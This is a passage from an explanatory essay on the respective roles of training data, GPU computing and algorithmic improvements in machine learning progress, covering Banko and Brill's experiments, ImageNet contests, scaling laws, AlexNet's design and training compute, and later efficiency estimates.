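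Extra text also changed which program was best. The simple counting program was among the best with a million words and the worst with a billion, while the program that did worst with a million improved greatly. Comparisons on small collections, which were common at the field's conferences, could therefore mislead researchers about which program would do best with more text.

Banko and Brill give exact figures for two pairs of words:

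| Choice | Errors with 1 million words | Errors with 1 billion words |
|---|---|---|
| then / than | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| among / between | 18.2% | 9.8% |

So a thousand times more text removed two-thirds of the errors on the first pair and just under half on the second.

They looked at a sample of the errors that one program still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained a helpful word that had never appeared in the program's training text, so more text might have fixed the error. In 42%, the few surrounding words were not enough to determine the right choice, as in "It's like you're king of the hill", and no amount of text would have helped a program that looked only at those words. The remaining 1% were mistakes in the newspaper text itself.

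### The argument that data beats cleverness

Translation researchers at Google reached a similar result with web text. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes a model built from 2 trillion tokens that stored up to 300 billion sequences of words. Any such model needs a rule for sequences that never occurred in its text, like the blend of three estimates that Jelinek's group used. The paper introduced a very crude rule called Stupid Backoff, which uses the count of a shorter sequence and applies a fixed discount. As the text grew, the results approached those of a much more elaborate rule, probably because a larger text leaves fewer unseen sequences, so the rule for handling them matters less.

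Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, all at Google, turned such results into a general argument in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They noted that speech recognition and translation had advanced the most because people already transcribe speech and translate documents every day, which produces examples to learn from. Easier tasks, such as marking parts of speech, had no such supply. Writing knowledge down by hand was too expensive to compete. One project had spent $10,000 a page encoding a chemistry textbook for a reasoning program.

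"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" claimed that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" that have less data. It suggested that a method often needs a certain amount of data before it works well. For example, James Hays and Alexei Efros wrote a program that removes an unwanted object from a photograph and fills the hole with part of another photograph. The results were poor when the program had thousands of photographs to draw on, but the same program worked well with millions.

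The Noisy Channel's *the unreasonable effectiveness of data* (2009), a blog post that collected reactions to the article, quotes a critic who objected to how it set structure against statistics. The objection is only partly fair, since Halevy and colleagues call the choice between hand-written grammars and word counts a "false dichotomy" and praise a system that used logic to combine facts from 100 million web pages. Another response, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Google* (2009), argued that simple models with a lot of data win only some of the time.

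Banko and Brill's experiments support that second objection. A simple program trained on a lot of text beat a better one trained on a little. But when every program had a billion words, the simplest came last. Extra data can make up for a weak method, but a better method can use the same data, and the claim by Halevy and colleagues leaves out that comparison.

### A million pictures without neural networks

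The first ImageNet contests let computer vision researchers see for themselves what a lot of data would do. The support vector machines that won in 2010 and 2011 could learn from about 1.2 million labelled photographs, over a hundred times as many as Caltech 101 held.

| Contest | Teams | Lowest top-5 error without a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 6 | 26.2% |

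Top-5 error is the share of pictures for which all five of a program's guesses were wrong. Some categories changed each year, so figures from different years are not exactly comparable. On the 2010 test pictures, the best published result before 2012 was 25.7%, from a different way of summarising hand-designed features. Two years of work on the older methods had therefore reduced the error by about 2.5 points.

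Li was disappointed. She called the 2010 winner "only a slight improvement over cutting-edge work found elsewhere in our field", according to Understanding AI. After the second contest, she wondered whether the critics had been right that ImageNet was too much for most programs.

The contests show that a large set of labelled pictures was not enough to transform image recognition. They cannot show how much the pictures helped, because every team had the same number and nobody reported how the winning programs would have done with a tenth as many. The older methods probably benefited only in part, because extra pictures helped them draw better lines between categories but did little to improve the features, which people had mostly fixed beforehand. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the AlexNet paper, gives a similar explanation, arguing that hand-engineered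 methods do not scale as well as general-purpose learning.

### Do breakthroughs wait for datasets?

Alexander Wissner-Gross argued in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016) that a lack of data had usually delayed advances in AI. For six famous advances, he calculated how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time.

| Advance | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|
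| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 years | under 1 year |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz Jeopardy!, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

The algorithms were on average 18 years old and the datasets under 3. Wissner-Gross concluded that datasets might have been holding progress back, and that old algorithms in the literature still needed someone to find the right data for them.

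The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because he chose only "the most publicized AI advances" of the past thirty years, so every dataset on the list belongs to a success. A fair test would also have to count datasets like Tiny Images, which was far larger than ImageNet but produced nothing as famous. ImageNet itself was available for the 2010 and 2011 contests, which brought little progress.

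His choice of dates also favours his conclusion. He dated each algorithm from an early version, of which the winning program used "a variant", but he dated each dataset from roughly the version that the program used. GoogLeNet was a convolutional network, so he counted its algorithm as 25 years old. If he had counted from AlexNet, which had shown two years earlier how to train such a network on ImageNet, the algorithm would be younger than the dataset. His table also has no column for hardware, although Deep Blue relied on specially built chess chips.

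Even with perfect dates, cause and effect could be reversed, because people tend to build a dataset for a task when they think programs are nearly ready for it. A new dataset would then often come shortly before an advance even if it had not caused one.

### What ten times more data buys

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect of data on neural networks more systematically. The researchers, at the Chinese company Baidu, used about 50 years of GPU time to study four kinds of task. They took random portions of each training set, starting with 0.1% or less and roughly doubling the size each time. For each portion they looked for the network size that worked best, then recorded that network's error on examples it had not seen.

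In every task the error followed a power law:

error = α · m^β.

Here m is the number of training examples, α is a constant that depends on the task and the method, and β is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. Multiplying the data by ten multiplies the error by 10^β, whatever the starting point. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the exponents.

| Task | What counts as error | β | Effect of ten times more data | Data needed to halve the error |
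|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photograph | first guess wrong | −0.309 | 51% lower | 9 times more |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | −0.299 | 50% lower | 10 times more |
| Translation | wrong words or word pieces | −0.128 | 26% lower | 225 times more |
| Predicting the next word | penalty for giving the actual word a low probability | −0.066 | 14% lower | 39,000 times more |

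The last row uses a different kind of measure, so a penalty 14% lower does not mean 14% fewer wrong guesses.

Suppose a network's first guess is wrong for 40% of photographs. Training it on ten times as many pictures would cut this to about 20%, and on a hundred times as many to about 10%. The first tenfold increase removes 20 points and the second only 10, although the second takes ten times as many new pictures.

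These gains also depend on larger networks and more computing. The best network size for photographs grew as m^0.573, where m is the number of pictures, so ten times as many pictures needed about 3.7 times as many weights. If the arithmetic per picture grows in proportion to the weights, each pass through the larger collection takes about 37 times as much computing.

Different designs mostly shared the same exponent. Two quite different kinds of network for predicting words had values of β within about 1% of each other, so a better design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues think Banko and Brill's results with older statistical programs also follow a power law, and the errors on the two pairs of words imply exponents of about −0.16 and −0.09.

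The law fails when there is very little data. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, the networks did little better than guessing among the thousand ImageNet categories. Training sets drawn from Caltech 101 were usually about that small, which may help explain why neural networks looked unpromising before ImageNet, though the tasks differ because Caltech 101 had only 101 categories.

### Three hundred million pictures

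In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) pointed out that GPU power and network size had grown a great deal since 2012, while the largest training set had stayed at about a million pictures. To test training beyond ImageNet's scale, they used JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million web images. A program labelled the images using web text, links between pages and user behaviour, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. For instance, some pictures of tortoise-shell glasses were labelled "tortoise".

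They trained a network on 10, 30, 100 or 300 million of these pictures, then trained it further on a smaller set to find and outline every object in a photograph. The standard score for that task, which runs from 0 to 100, was 31.9 after 30 million pictures and 36.8 after 300 million. Over the whole range, each tenfold increase in the number of pictures added about the same number of points. At that rate, the next five points would need another 2.7 billion pictures.

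A logarithmic law and a power law both describe shrinking returns, and they are hard to tell apart over a short range. If the error starts at 20%, a logarithmic law might reduce it to 16%, 12% and 8% after three successive tenfold increases in data, while a power law with the same first step would reduce it to 16%, 12.8% and 10.2%. The logarithmic law must eventually fail, because it would take the error below zero.

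On ImageNet itself, the extra pictures reduced error much less than a power law would predict. When Sun and colleagues pretrained the network on JFT-300M, which has about 250 times as many pictures as ImageNet's training set, the share of ImageNet pictures it got wrong on its first guess fell from 22.5% to 20.8%. The exponent for photographs, −0.309, would have predicted an error of about 4%. That exponent applies when the added pictures are of the same kind, their labels are equally good and the network grows to match, and none of these conditions held here. Wrong and ambiguous labels in ImageNet's own test pictures also limit how low the error can go.

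### More examples or better ones?

Labels made by a program are cheap, but they can cancel the benefit of a larger training set. Banko and Brill estimated that checking the part of speech of every word in a billion-word text by hand would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million, even at $10 an hour. To avoid hand labeling, they trained ten copies of a program on random samples from a million words with known answers, let all ten guess the missing words in new text, and added a guess to the training set only when all ten agreed.

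Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% after adding 100 million words labeled with guesses on which copies of the program agreed. After 500 million words, it had fallen to 95.9%, below where it started. Adding every guess, including those on which the copies disagreed, lowered it to 76.0%. A billion words with correct answers gave 98.8%.

Labelling helped more when a program chose what people should label. In another experiment, Banko and Brill simulated labelling the same number of examples but drew half of them from the cases on which the ten copies disagreed most. This worked better than choosing examples at random, and it worked better still with a larger pool of text to choose from.

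Sun and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Their network scored 31.9 at finding objects after training on 30 million automatically labelled pictures, but the same network scored 34.5 after training on ImageNet's 1.2 million human-checked pictures. The comparison is rough, because the ImageNet network saw about 180 million pictures in training, counting repeats, and the other saw only 120 million. With 300 million automatically labelled pictures, the network scored higher than the one trained on ImageNet.

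Google researchers later moved from 300 million pictures to nearly 3 billion, as *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) describes. The same network did better when trained on the larger collection, even at a stage when training on the smaller one had not yet used every picture. Neither training run had repeated a picture by then, so the number of different pictures cannot explain that early gain. The larger collection probably also had better labels or a more useful mix of pictures.

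### Where the gains level off

Adding data to a network of fixed size works only up to a point. When Hestness and colleagues kept the size constant, the error followed the power law for a while and then settled at a constant:

error = α · m^β + γ.

The constant γ is the error that remains when the network can no longer improve. A speech network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at about 170 hours of recordings, while one with 6 million weights kept improving until about 860 hours. A network with 87 million weights stayed close to the power law up to much larger amounts of data.

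Image networks behaved similarly. The 300 million pictures raised the object-finding score of a 50-layer network by 1.87 points and that of a 152-layer network by 3 points. An earlier study had trained networks on 100 million Flickr photographs and found that adding data eventually stopped helping. Sun and colleagues think this was mainly because its networks were smaller, though the photographs were also less varied and their labels noisier. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), which surveyed several such experiments, found that network size limited the results in all of them.

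Larger networks need more computing power, and even Google ran short of it. Sun and colleagues had planned about ten passes through the 300 million pictures but stopped after four, while the score was still rising. Those four passes had taken 50 GPUs about two months.

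## What happened when graphics chips and a large dataset met in 2012?

In the autumn of 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the third ImageNet contest with a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for games. Their top-5 error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best team, which used hand-designed features. The network, later named AlexNet, is the best-known case of GPUs and web pictures being used together. The team also tested many of the network's parts separately, which gives some idea of how much the chips, the pictures and the design each contributed.

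### Inside the network

AlexNet has eight layers of adjustable weights. The first five are convolutional and the last three are fully connected, meaning that every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. The network takes the colour values of a picture 224 pixels square and produces 1,000 probabilities, one for each category in the contest.

The first layer has 96 filters. Each one covers a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights. The filters move across the picture four pixels at a time, stopping at 55 by 55 positions, so the layer's 34,848 weights take part in about 105 million multiplications per picture. The first fully connected layer joins 9,216 inputs to 4,096 outputs. It has 37.7 million weights but uses each only once per picture.

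*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes AlexNet, a network with 60 million weights. The layer sizes in the paper imply that the five convolutional layers hold about 4% of those weights but do about 92% of the network's 0.72 billion multiplications, which is why AlexNet needed fast chips. The fully connected layers hold the rest of the weights and are the main reason it was prone to overfitting.

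The team used GTX 580 cards, whose 3 GB of memory limited the size of network that one card could train. They split AlexNet across two cards, putting half of the filters on each, and it took up about 2 GB per card. The cards exchanged results only at certain layers, which kept copying time small compared with the time spent on arithmetic. For example, filters in the third layer take input from all the filters in the second, while filters in the fourth take input only from third-layer filters on the same card.

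Training took five to six days, for 90 passes through 1.2 million pictures. Hsu reports that the computer stood in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house. According to the slides that the team showed at the contest, the GPUs trained on one batch of pictures while the computer copied the next batch to the cards and the CPU altered a third and loaded a fourth from disk.

### Where the eleven points came from

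The winning error rate of 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. The runner-up had also averaged several classifiers, so the contest comparison is fair, but a single network would have done worse.

| 2012 contest | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Best entry without a neural network | 26.2% |
| One network | 18.2% |
| Average of five similar networks | 16.4% |
| One network, first trained on all 15 million ImageNet pictures | 16.6% |
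| Average of seven: the five, plus two first trained on all 15 million pictures | 15.3% |

One network trained only on the contest's pictures beat the best rival by 8 percentage points. Averaging five networks widened the lead by 1.8 points, and adding two networks trained on the full collection widened it by another 1.1.

The fourth row is the team's only test of more data. The team trained a network to sort 15 million pictures into 22,000 categories, then trained it further on the contest's own pictures. With twelve times as many pictures, the error fell from 18.2% to 16.6%, but some of that drop may have come from an added sixth convolutional layer.

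The team tried several other changes one at a time, mostly on the 2010 contest's pictures:

| Change | Fewer wrong first guesses | Lower top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many filters in most convolutional layers, using two cards instead of one | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Scaling down a unit's output when units for neighbouring filters respond strongly | 1.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Letting the regions that summarise each filter's results overlap | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |
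| Randomly shifting the colour and brightness of training pictures | over 1 point | not reported |
| Keeping a middle convolutional layer instead of removing it | about 2 points | not reported |

The first row understates the value of the extra filters a little, because the smaller network kept its last convolutional layer and its fully connected layers at full size. Even so, one card would probably have been enough to win. Adding 1.2 points to the single network's 18.2% gives 19.4%, almost seven points better than the best rival. The larger network on two cards also trained slightly faster than the smaller one on a single card.

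None of these changes explains most of the 8-point lead. Two other choices probably mattered more, one because it sped up training and the other because it made it possible to use a large network.

### A faster curve

Units traditionally computed their outputs with curves that flatten out at both ends, such as y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Backpropagation multiplies the error by the slope of the curve as it passes the error down through the network, so almost none of the error gets through where the curve is nearly flat. The slope of the example curve is 0.25 at x = 0 but only about 0.007 at x = 5, so a unit with a large total learns very slowly.

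AlexNet uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 for every positive x, however large. The team compared it with tanh, an S-shaped function, in a four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a small standard collection of pictures. The network with ReLUs reached 25% error on the training pictures six times faster than the one with tanh.

If ReLUs' sixfold speed gain over tanh had held for AlexNet, training it with tanh would have taken about a month instead of five and a half days. The team cautioned that the gain varies with a network's design, but wrote that they could not have experimented with networks this large without ReLUs. Understanding AI describes AlexNet as "simply far larger" than LeCun's networks of the 1990s, with few differences in design. That description understates the importance of ReLUs, which may have saved as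 much time as replacing one well-programmed CPU with one GPU. ReLUs did not depend on GPUs or web data, and Hinton and a colleague had used them in a smaller network in 2010.

### Too few pictures, even with ImageNet

Picking one category out of a thousand takes about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels provide about 12 million bits. The team pointed out that this is too little to determine the network's 60 million weights, and they wrote in their slides, "It overfits a lot."

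They reduced overfitting in two main ways. One was to enlarge the training set with altered copies of its pictures. They stored each picture at 256 by 256 pixels and trained on random 224 by 224 pieces, sometimes flipped left to right. With 32 × 32 positions and two orientations, each picture has 2,048 versions, though they all look much alike. Without this step, the team wrote, overfitting would have forced them to use much smaller networks. The CPU made the altered pictures while the GPUs were busy, so this added no training time.

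The other was dropout, which Hinton's group had just developed. For each training picture, the program sets the output of each unit in the first two fully connected layers to zero with a probability of one half. A unit cannot rely on any particular other unit being active, so it has to learn something useful alongside many different combinations of units. When the trained network is used, all the units are active and the program halves their outputs. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, so about half of AlexNet's training computation compensated for having too few pictures.

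### How long would CPUs have taken?

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates AlexNet's training compute in two ways. Counting operations, with the same formula as Dive into Deep Learning, gives

1.2 million pictures × 90 passes × about 0.72 billion steps × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware. Two cards with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second each, running for 5.5 days at an assumed third of their peak, would do about 5 × 10^17 operations. Dive into Deep Learning gives a higher estimate, 6.5 × 10^17, because it assumes a billion steps per picture.

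Spread over 5.5 days, 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP is about 10^12 a second, or 500 billion for each card. The published speedups, which range from Intel's 2.5 times to the 40 times that Cireşan and colleagues measured and beyond, then give the time that two CPUs would have needed:

| Speed of one card relative to one CPU | One training run on two CPUs | Runs in a year | Time for the five ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|
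| (two GTX 580 cards, for comparison) | 5.5 days | 66 | 4 weeks |
| 2.5 times | 2 weeks | 26 | 10 weeks |
| 10 times | 8 weeks | 6 | 9 months |
| 40 times | 7 months | 1 | 3 years |

The CPUs of the time were slower than the row for 2.5 times implies. Two Intel Core i7-960 chips, released in 2009, could together do at most 204 billion operations a second. Even at that peak speed, they would have needed 27 days, about five times as long as the cards.

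Two later studies timed AlexNet itself on CPUs. In *Comparative Study of Deep Learning Software Frameworks*, Bahrampour, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2015) used a six-core Intel Xeon and an Nvidia Titan X, a card several times faster than the GTX 580. They timed how long popular software packages took to compute the weight changes for 256 pictures. On the GPU, the better packages took about 0.4 seconds. On the CPU, the Torch package took 8.4 seconds for a slightly simplified version of the network, while Caffe, the usual choice for image networks, took 43 seconds. At those rates, 90 passes through the training set would take two days on the GPU, 41 days with Torch on the CPU, and seven months with Caffe on the CPU.

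Caffe was slow on CPUs mostly because of how it was programmed. Hadjis, Abuzaid and colleagues (2015) found in *Caffe con Troll* that it ran the convolutions on one picture at a time, which produced matrices too thin to divide efficiently among the cores. On one such matrix product, eight cores were four times slower than one. When they processed all 256 pictures together, the whole network ran 4.5 times faster on an eight-core CPU.

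| Rented Amazon machine | Speed relative to a GPU running Caffe |
|---|---|
| Eight-core CPU, standard Caffe | 0.12 |
| Eight-core CPU, improved program | 0.53 |
| Two CPUs with 16 cores in all, improved program | 1.02 |

The GPU in this comparison had a peak speed of 1.3 trillion operations a second, a little below the GTX 580's, and took 2.75 seconds to process 256 pictures. The machine with two CPUs could therefore have trained AlexNet in about 13 days, close to the shortest time in the earlier table. But each of its CPUs was rated at 0.7 trillion operations a second, seven times the Core i7-960's rating. Renting the eight-core machine would also have cost about 2.6 times as much as renting the GPU for the same training.

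Training AlexNet once without GPUs was possible in 2012, but it would have taken one or two ordinary computers between a month and most of a year. A large company could have done it much sooner. By Epoch AI's estimates, two of the n-gram language models Google built in 2007 took 7.7 × 10^17 and 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, both more than AlexNet, on 400 and 1,500 processors. *ImageNet Training in Minutes* (2017) reports training AlexNet in 11 minutes on 1,024 CPUs, using a new method that kept training accurate with very large batches.

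A shorter training run would also have been nearly as accurate. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained a copy of AlexNet that reached 78.8% top-5 accuracy after 62 passes. The remaining 28 passes added 0.3 points. Stopping after 62 passes would cut every time in the table by almost a third.

### A year of retraining

The project needed more than one training run because nobody knew in advance which design would work. According to Hsu, Krizhevsky adjusted and retrained the network constantly for about a year before it beat its rivals. The number of runs in the table is only a rough guide, since he must have abandoned some runs early and tried some ideas on smaller networks. Still, someone who can do 66 full runs can test the number of layers, filter sizes and dropout strength, while someone limited to six has to guess most of these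 and someone limited to one has to guess them all.

The GPU therefore mattered mainly because it made trial and error affordable. Two students could search for a good design on a home computer instead of needing the kind of cluster that only a few companies had. Google had such a cluster, but the network it trained on YouTube frames did not change how other researchers worked.

### Speech recognition, with hardly any web data

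Neural networks had their first large successes on GPUs in speech recognition, between 2009 and 2012. Speech recognisers still relied on hidden Markov models, as Jelinek's group had at IBM. They cut a recording into short slices, usually a hundred a second, and summarised each slice as a list of numbers. They then judged how well each slice matched each state in the chain of sounds. Most did this with Gaussian mixture models, which describe the numbers typical of each state as a blend of bell curves.

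Hinton's group in Toronto, and then Microsoft researchers working with it, replaced the bell curves with a deep neural network that takes several neighbouring slices at once and gives a probability for every state. They kept the rest of the recogniser, including the n-gram language model, so this was a smaller change from earlier methods than AlexNet was.

In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) brought together the views of four research groups that had tried using deep networks for speech recognition. They wrote that these networks had beaten Gaussian mixtures on a variety of tests, "sometimes by a large margin".

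Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, became the standard test. Deep networks did modestly better on it than the best older systems. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports that IBM's elaborate system with Gaussian mixtures got 15.2% of words wrong in a government evaluation in 2004. By 2015, several laboratories were getting 12 to 14% wrong with deep networks in much simpler systems.

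Speech is useful evidence because the data was old and did not come from the web. Researchers had been testing recognisers on Switchboard, a research collection of recordings, since at least 1995, when a good one got 43% of the words wrong. The deep networks' gain on such recordings must therefore have come largely from computing and better methods. Both had changed, and nobody seems to have trained the same networks on CPUs to find out how much the GPUs mattered, so the case for the chips rests on the fact that the researchers used them.

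These networks also learned from a lot of data. Researchers often trained them on 300 hours of Switchboard, which at a hundred slices a second is 108 million slices. A program can label each slice by lining up the recording with its transcript. Neighbouring slices are very similar, so they are far less useful than 108 million separate examples, but the contest set had only 1.2 million pictures. People had transcribed enough speech to train a large network before ImageNet provided the first large enough set of labelled photographs.

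More training data later helped speech recognition as well. In *Deep Speech* (2014), a network trained on 300 hours of Switchboard telephone calls got 25.9% of the words in a standard test wrong. With another 2,000 hours of calls, the error fell to 16.0%, though that result also came from averaging four larger networks.

### Did the chips and the pictures need each other?

Nobody in 2012 tested whether the dataset and the computing power were complements by varying each separately and then both together. The contest results are only a rough substitute for that test. Entries that used ImageNet without a neural network had error rates above 25%. Schmidhuber's group won contests with GPUs and small datasets, but Hsu notes that these wins did not change the field of computer vision. Only the Toronto team had both GPUs and a large dataset, and its error rate was 15.3%. This pattern fits the idea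 that the two were complements, but the methods and tasks changed along with the chips and data.

The AlexNet team's own experiments give more direct evidence that data and graphics cards were complements, since a shortage of either limited how far the team could use the other. The team found that 1.2 million pictures were enough to train networks too big for one card, so memory was holding them back. Without the extra cropped versions of those pictures, they would have needed much smaller networks, which would have left the cards with less to do.

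Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton never trained AlexNet on a fraction of the 1.2 million ImageNet pictures. A later curve for photographs by Hestness and colleagues suggests that using a tenth of the pictures would roughly double the share of wrong first guesses. For AlexNet, that would mean about 75% instead of 37.5% on the 2010 pictures, while the best older method got 45.7% wrong after training on all 1.2 million. The estimate is rough because Hestness and colleagues used a different network and chose the best size for each amount of data, but it suggests that a GPU and a Caltech-sized collection would not have been enough.

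Computing and data could also partly replace each other. Dropout took twice as much computing but reduced the need for labelled pictures, as did the cropped copies, which used the CPU's spare time. The claim that each "needed the other" is therefore too strong in general, but it is close to right for photographs in 2012, because the network was still short of both after the team had used these substitutes.

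In an epilogue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, the winners, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, praised the researchers who had developed convolutional networks but gave most of the credit to ImageNet, which they called "the essential missing ingredient". GPUs had been easy to program since 2007, while ImageNet appeared only in 2009. If ImageNet had appeared in 2000, the chips would have been missing instead.

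### How the field reacted

Many computer vision researchers did not expect a neural network to win. In the prologue to the reprint, the three recall that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. Most researchers assumed that a vision system needed careful design by people who understood the task.

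Krizhevsky presented the results to a full room at a conference in Florence in October 2012. According to Hsu, veteran researchers in the audience were not convinced. But LeCun stood up after the talk and called the result "an unequivocal turning point" for computer vision, according to Understanding AI. Li had planned to stay home in California with her baby, but flew in for the announcement when she saw the score.

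The doubts did not last long. Hinton and his two students set up a company with no product, intending to sell it, and Google bought it within months for $44 million. The three recall that the field moved to deep networks over the next year or two. Hsu writes that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards.

The result was also easy to reproduce. The team had published its GPU program, cuda-convnet, anyone could download the contest's images, and shops sold the graphics cards. A researcher who doubted the result could check it at home in about a week. Researchers could not do the same with Google's result, which had used 16,000 cores.

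Because researchers adopted the whole package at once, we can't tell much from the speed of the change about which part mattered most. By 2015 the error had fallen by a further factor of three, which the winners attributed to better hardware, more layers and "a host of technical advances".

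## How much of the credit belongs to better algorithms?

Researchers have estimated the contribution of better algorithms by rerunning an old network with new methods, by counting how much computing newer networks need to match an old score, and by fitting a formula to many networks to divide the gain among algorithms, computing and data. Better algorithms mattered a good deal by every approach, but the estimates differ widely, and none of them measures the leap of 2012 itself.

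### A digit reader from 1989 with the methods of 2022

In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues trained a network with 9,760 weights to read handwritten digits. In 2022 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it and then swapped in newer methods, keeping the network the same size and training it on the same number of images, 7,291. The original images are lost, so he used shrunken digits from MNIST. The table shows how many of 2,007 test digits the network misread after each cumulative change.

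| Change | Passes through the images | Test digits misread |
|---|---|---|
| None (1989 methods) | 23 | 82 |
| Output layer and error measure suited to choosing among categories | 23 | 87 |
| Newer rule for adjusting the weights | 23 | 72 |
| Random shifts of each image by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and ReLUs | 80 | 32 |

The changes cut the error rate from 4.1% to 1.6%. The first eliminated errors on the training images but slightly increased them on new ones, a case of overfitting. Shifting the images helped most. AlexNet had used versions of both image shifting and dropout.

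*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites this as an improvement made without additional compute or data. That slightly overstates the algorithms' contribution, because the final version needed 80 passes through the training data instead of 23. On the 1989 workstation, training would have taken almost 12 days instead of three. Karpathy found that extra passes did not help much with the old methods, so the extra computing helped much only in combination with the new ones.

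He also tried 50,000 training digits:

| | 7,291 digits | 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 misread | 54 misread |
| 2022 methods | 32 misread | 24 misread |

New methods alone removed 50 mistakes and more data alone removed 28, but the two together removed only 58. Algorithms and data were partly substitutes here, since both reduced overfitting. The runs with 50,000 digits also took more computing, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data.

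The network was tiny, which limits how far the result generalizes. Several later inventions, such as residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it), matter only in much larger networks. Karpathy concluded that going much further in 1989 would have required a bigger computer.

### The computing needed to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown took newer networks, mostly from public code, and counted the floating-point operations (FLOP) needed to train each one to the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of their copy of AlexNet. By 2019 the number needed had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made the same arithmetic about 11 times cheaper over that period.

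| Network | Saving from fewer passes | Saving in arithmetic per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needed 2.6 times as much arithmetic as AlexNet for each pass through the training data, but it reached AlexNet's score in so many fewer passes that it used less arithmetic in total. EfficientNet-b0 reached that score after only four passes.

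Hernandez and Brown credit several ideas. Designers removed connections that contributed little, added residual connections, and rescaled the signals inside the network during training, a step called batch normalisation. They also used programs to search for good designs and chose network sizes to fit the target score. Hernandez and Brown tested only some of these ideas directly. For example, shrinking a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015, to a size better suited to AlexNet's score cut the computation needed by a factor of 2.1. They could not get one of the newer networks to learn at all without batch normalisation.

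The figure of 44 depends on some training details. If the Toronto team had stopped training AlexNet after 62 passes through the data, when it was nearly as accurate, the saving would have been 30-fold. Changing how the learning rate (the size of each weight change) declined during training often raised the measured saving by a factor of two to four, though it barely changed the networks' final accuracy.

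The estimated rate of improvement also depends on the target score. An old design may never reach a very high score however much computing it gets, so a hard target makes newer algorithms look almost infinitely better. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing needed for 60% first-guess accuracy on ImageNet halves about every eight months, while the computing needed for 88% halves about every three weeks. Hernandez and Brown had found halving times of 16 months for AlexNet's score and 17 months for ResNet-50's, so the choice of target may matter mainly near the highest score anyone has achieved.

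### A formula for accuracy

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a target. They collected 124 image models with the score, date, training compute and number of training images of each, and fitted a formula for the share of test pictures that a model gets right on its first guess. Leaving out random noise, it is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The two inputs are an effective amount of computing and an effective amount of data:

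C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

They measured compute in multiples of AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and data in multiples of its 1.28 million images. For AlexNet itself, both logarithms are zero, so its predicted accuracy is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856, or 61%. Its actual accuracy was about 63%.

The fit uses the year as a proxy for better algorithms. Each year adds 0.159 to C, the same gain as training with 2.8 times as much compute. Allowing for uncertainty in the fit, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed about every nine months, with a plausible range of 4 to 25 months. The year adds almost nothing to D, so the new algorithms mostly reduced the need for compute, not data. The proxy is crude, though, because it credits algorithms with anything else that improved steadily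 after 2012.

Because the formula multiplies two S-shaped curves, it treats computing and data as complements, and adding only one of them raises accuracy only up to a limit. Under the formula, accuracy could never pass 85.6% with AlexNet's pictures and methods, however much computing was added, or 70.9% with AlexNet's computing, however many pictures were added.

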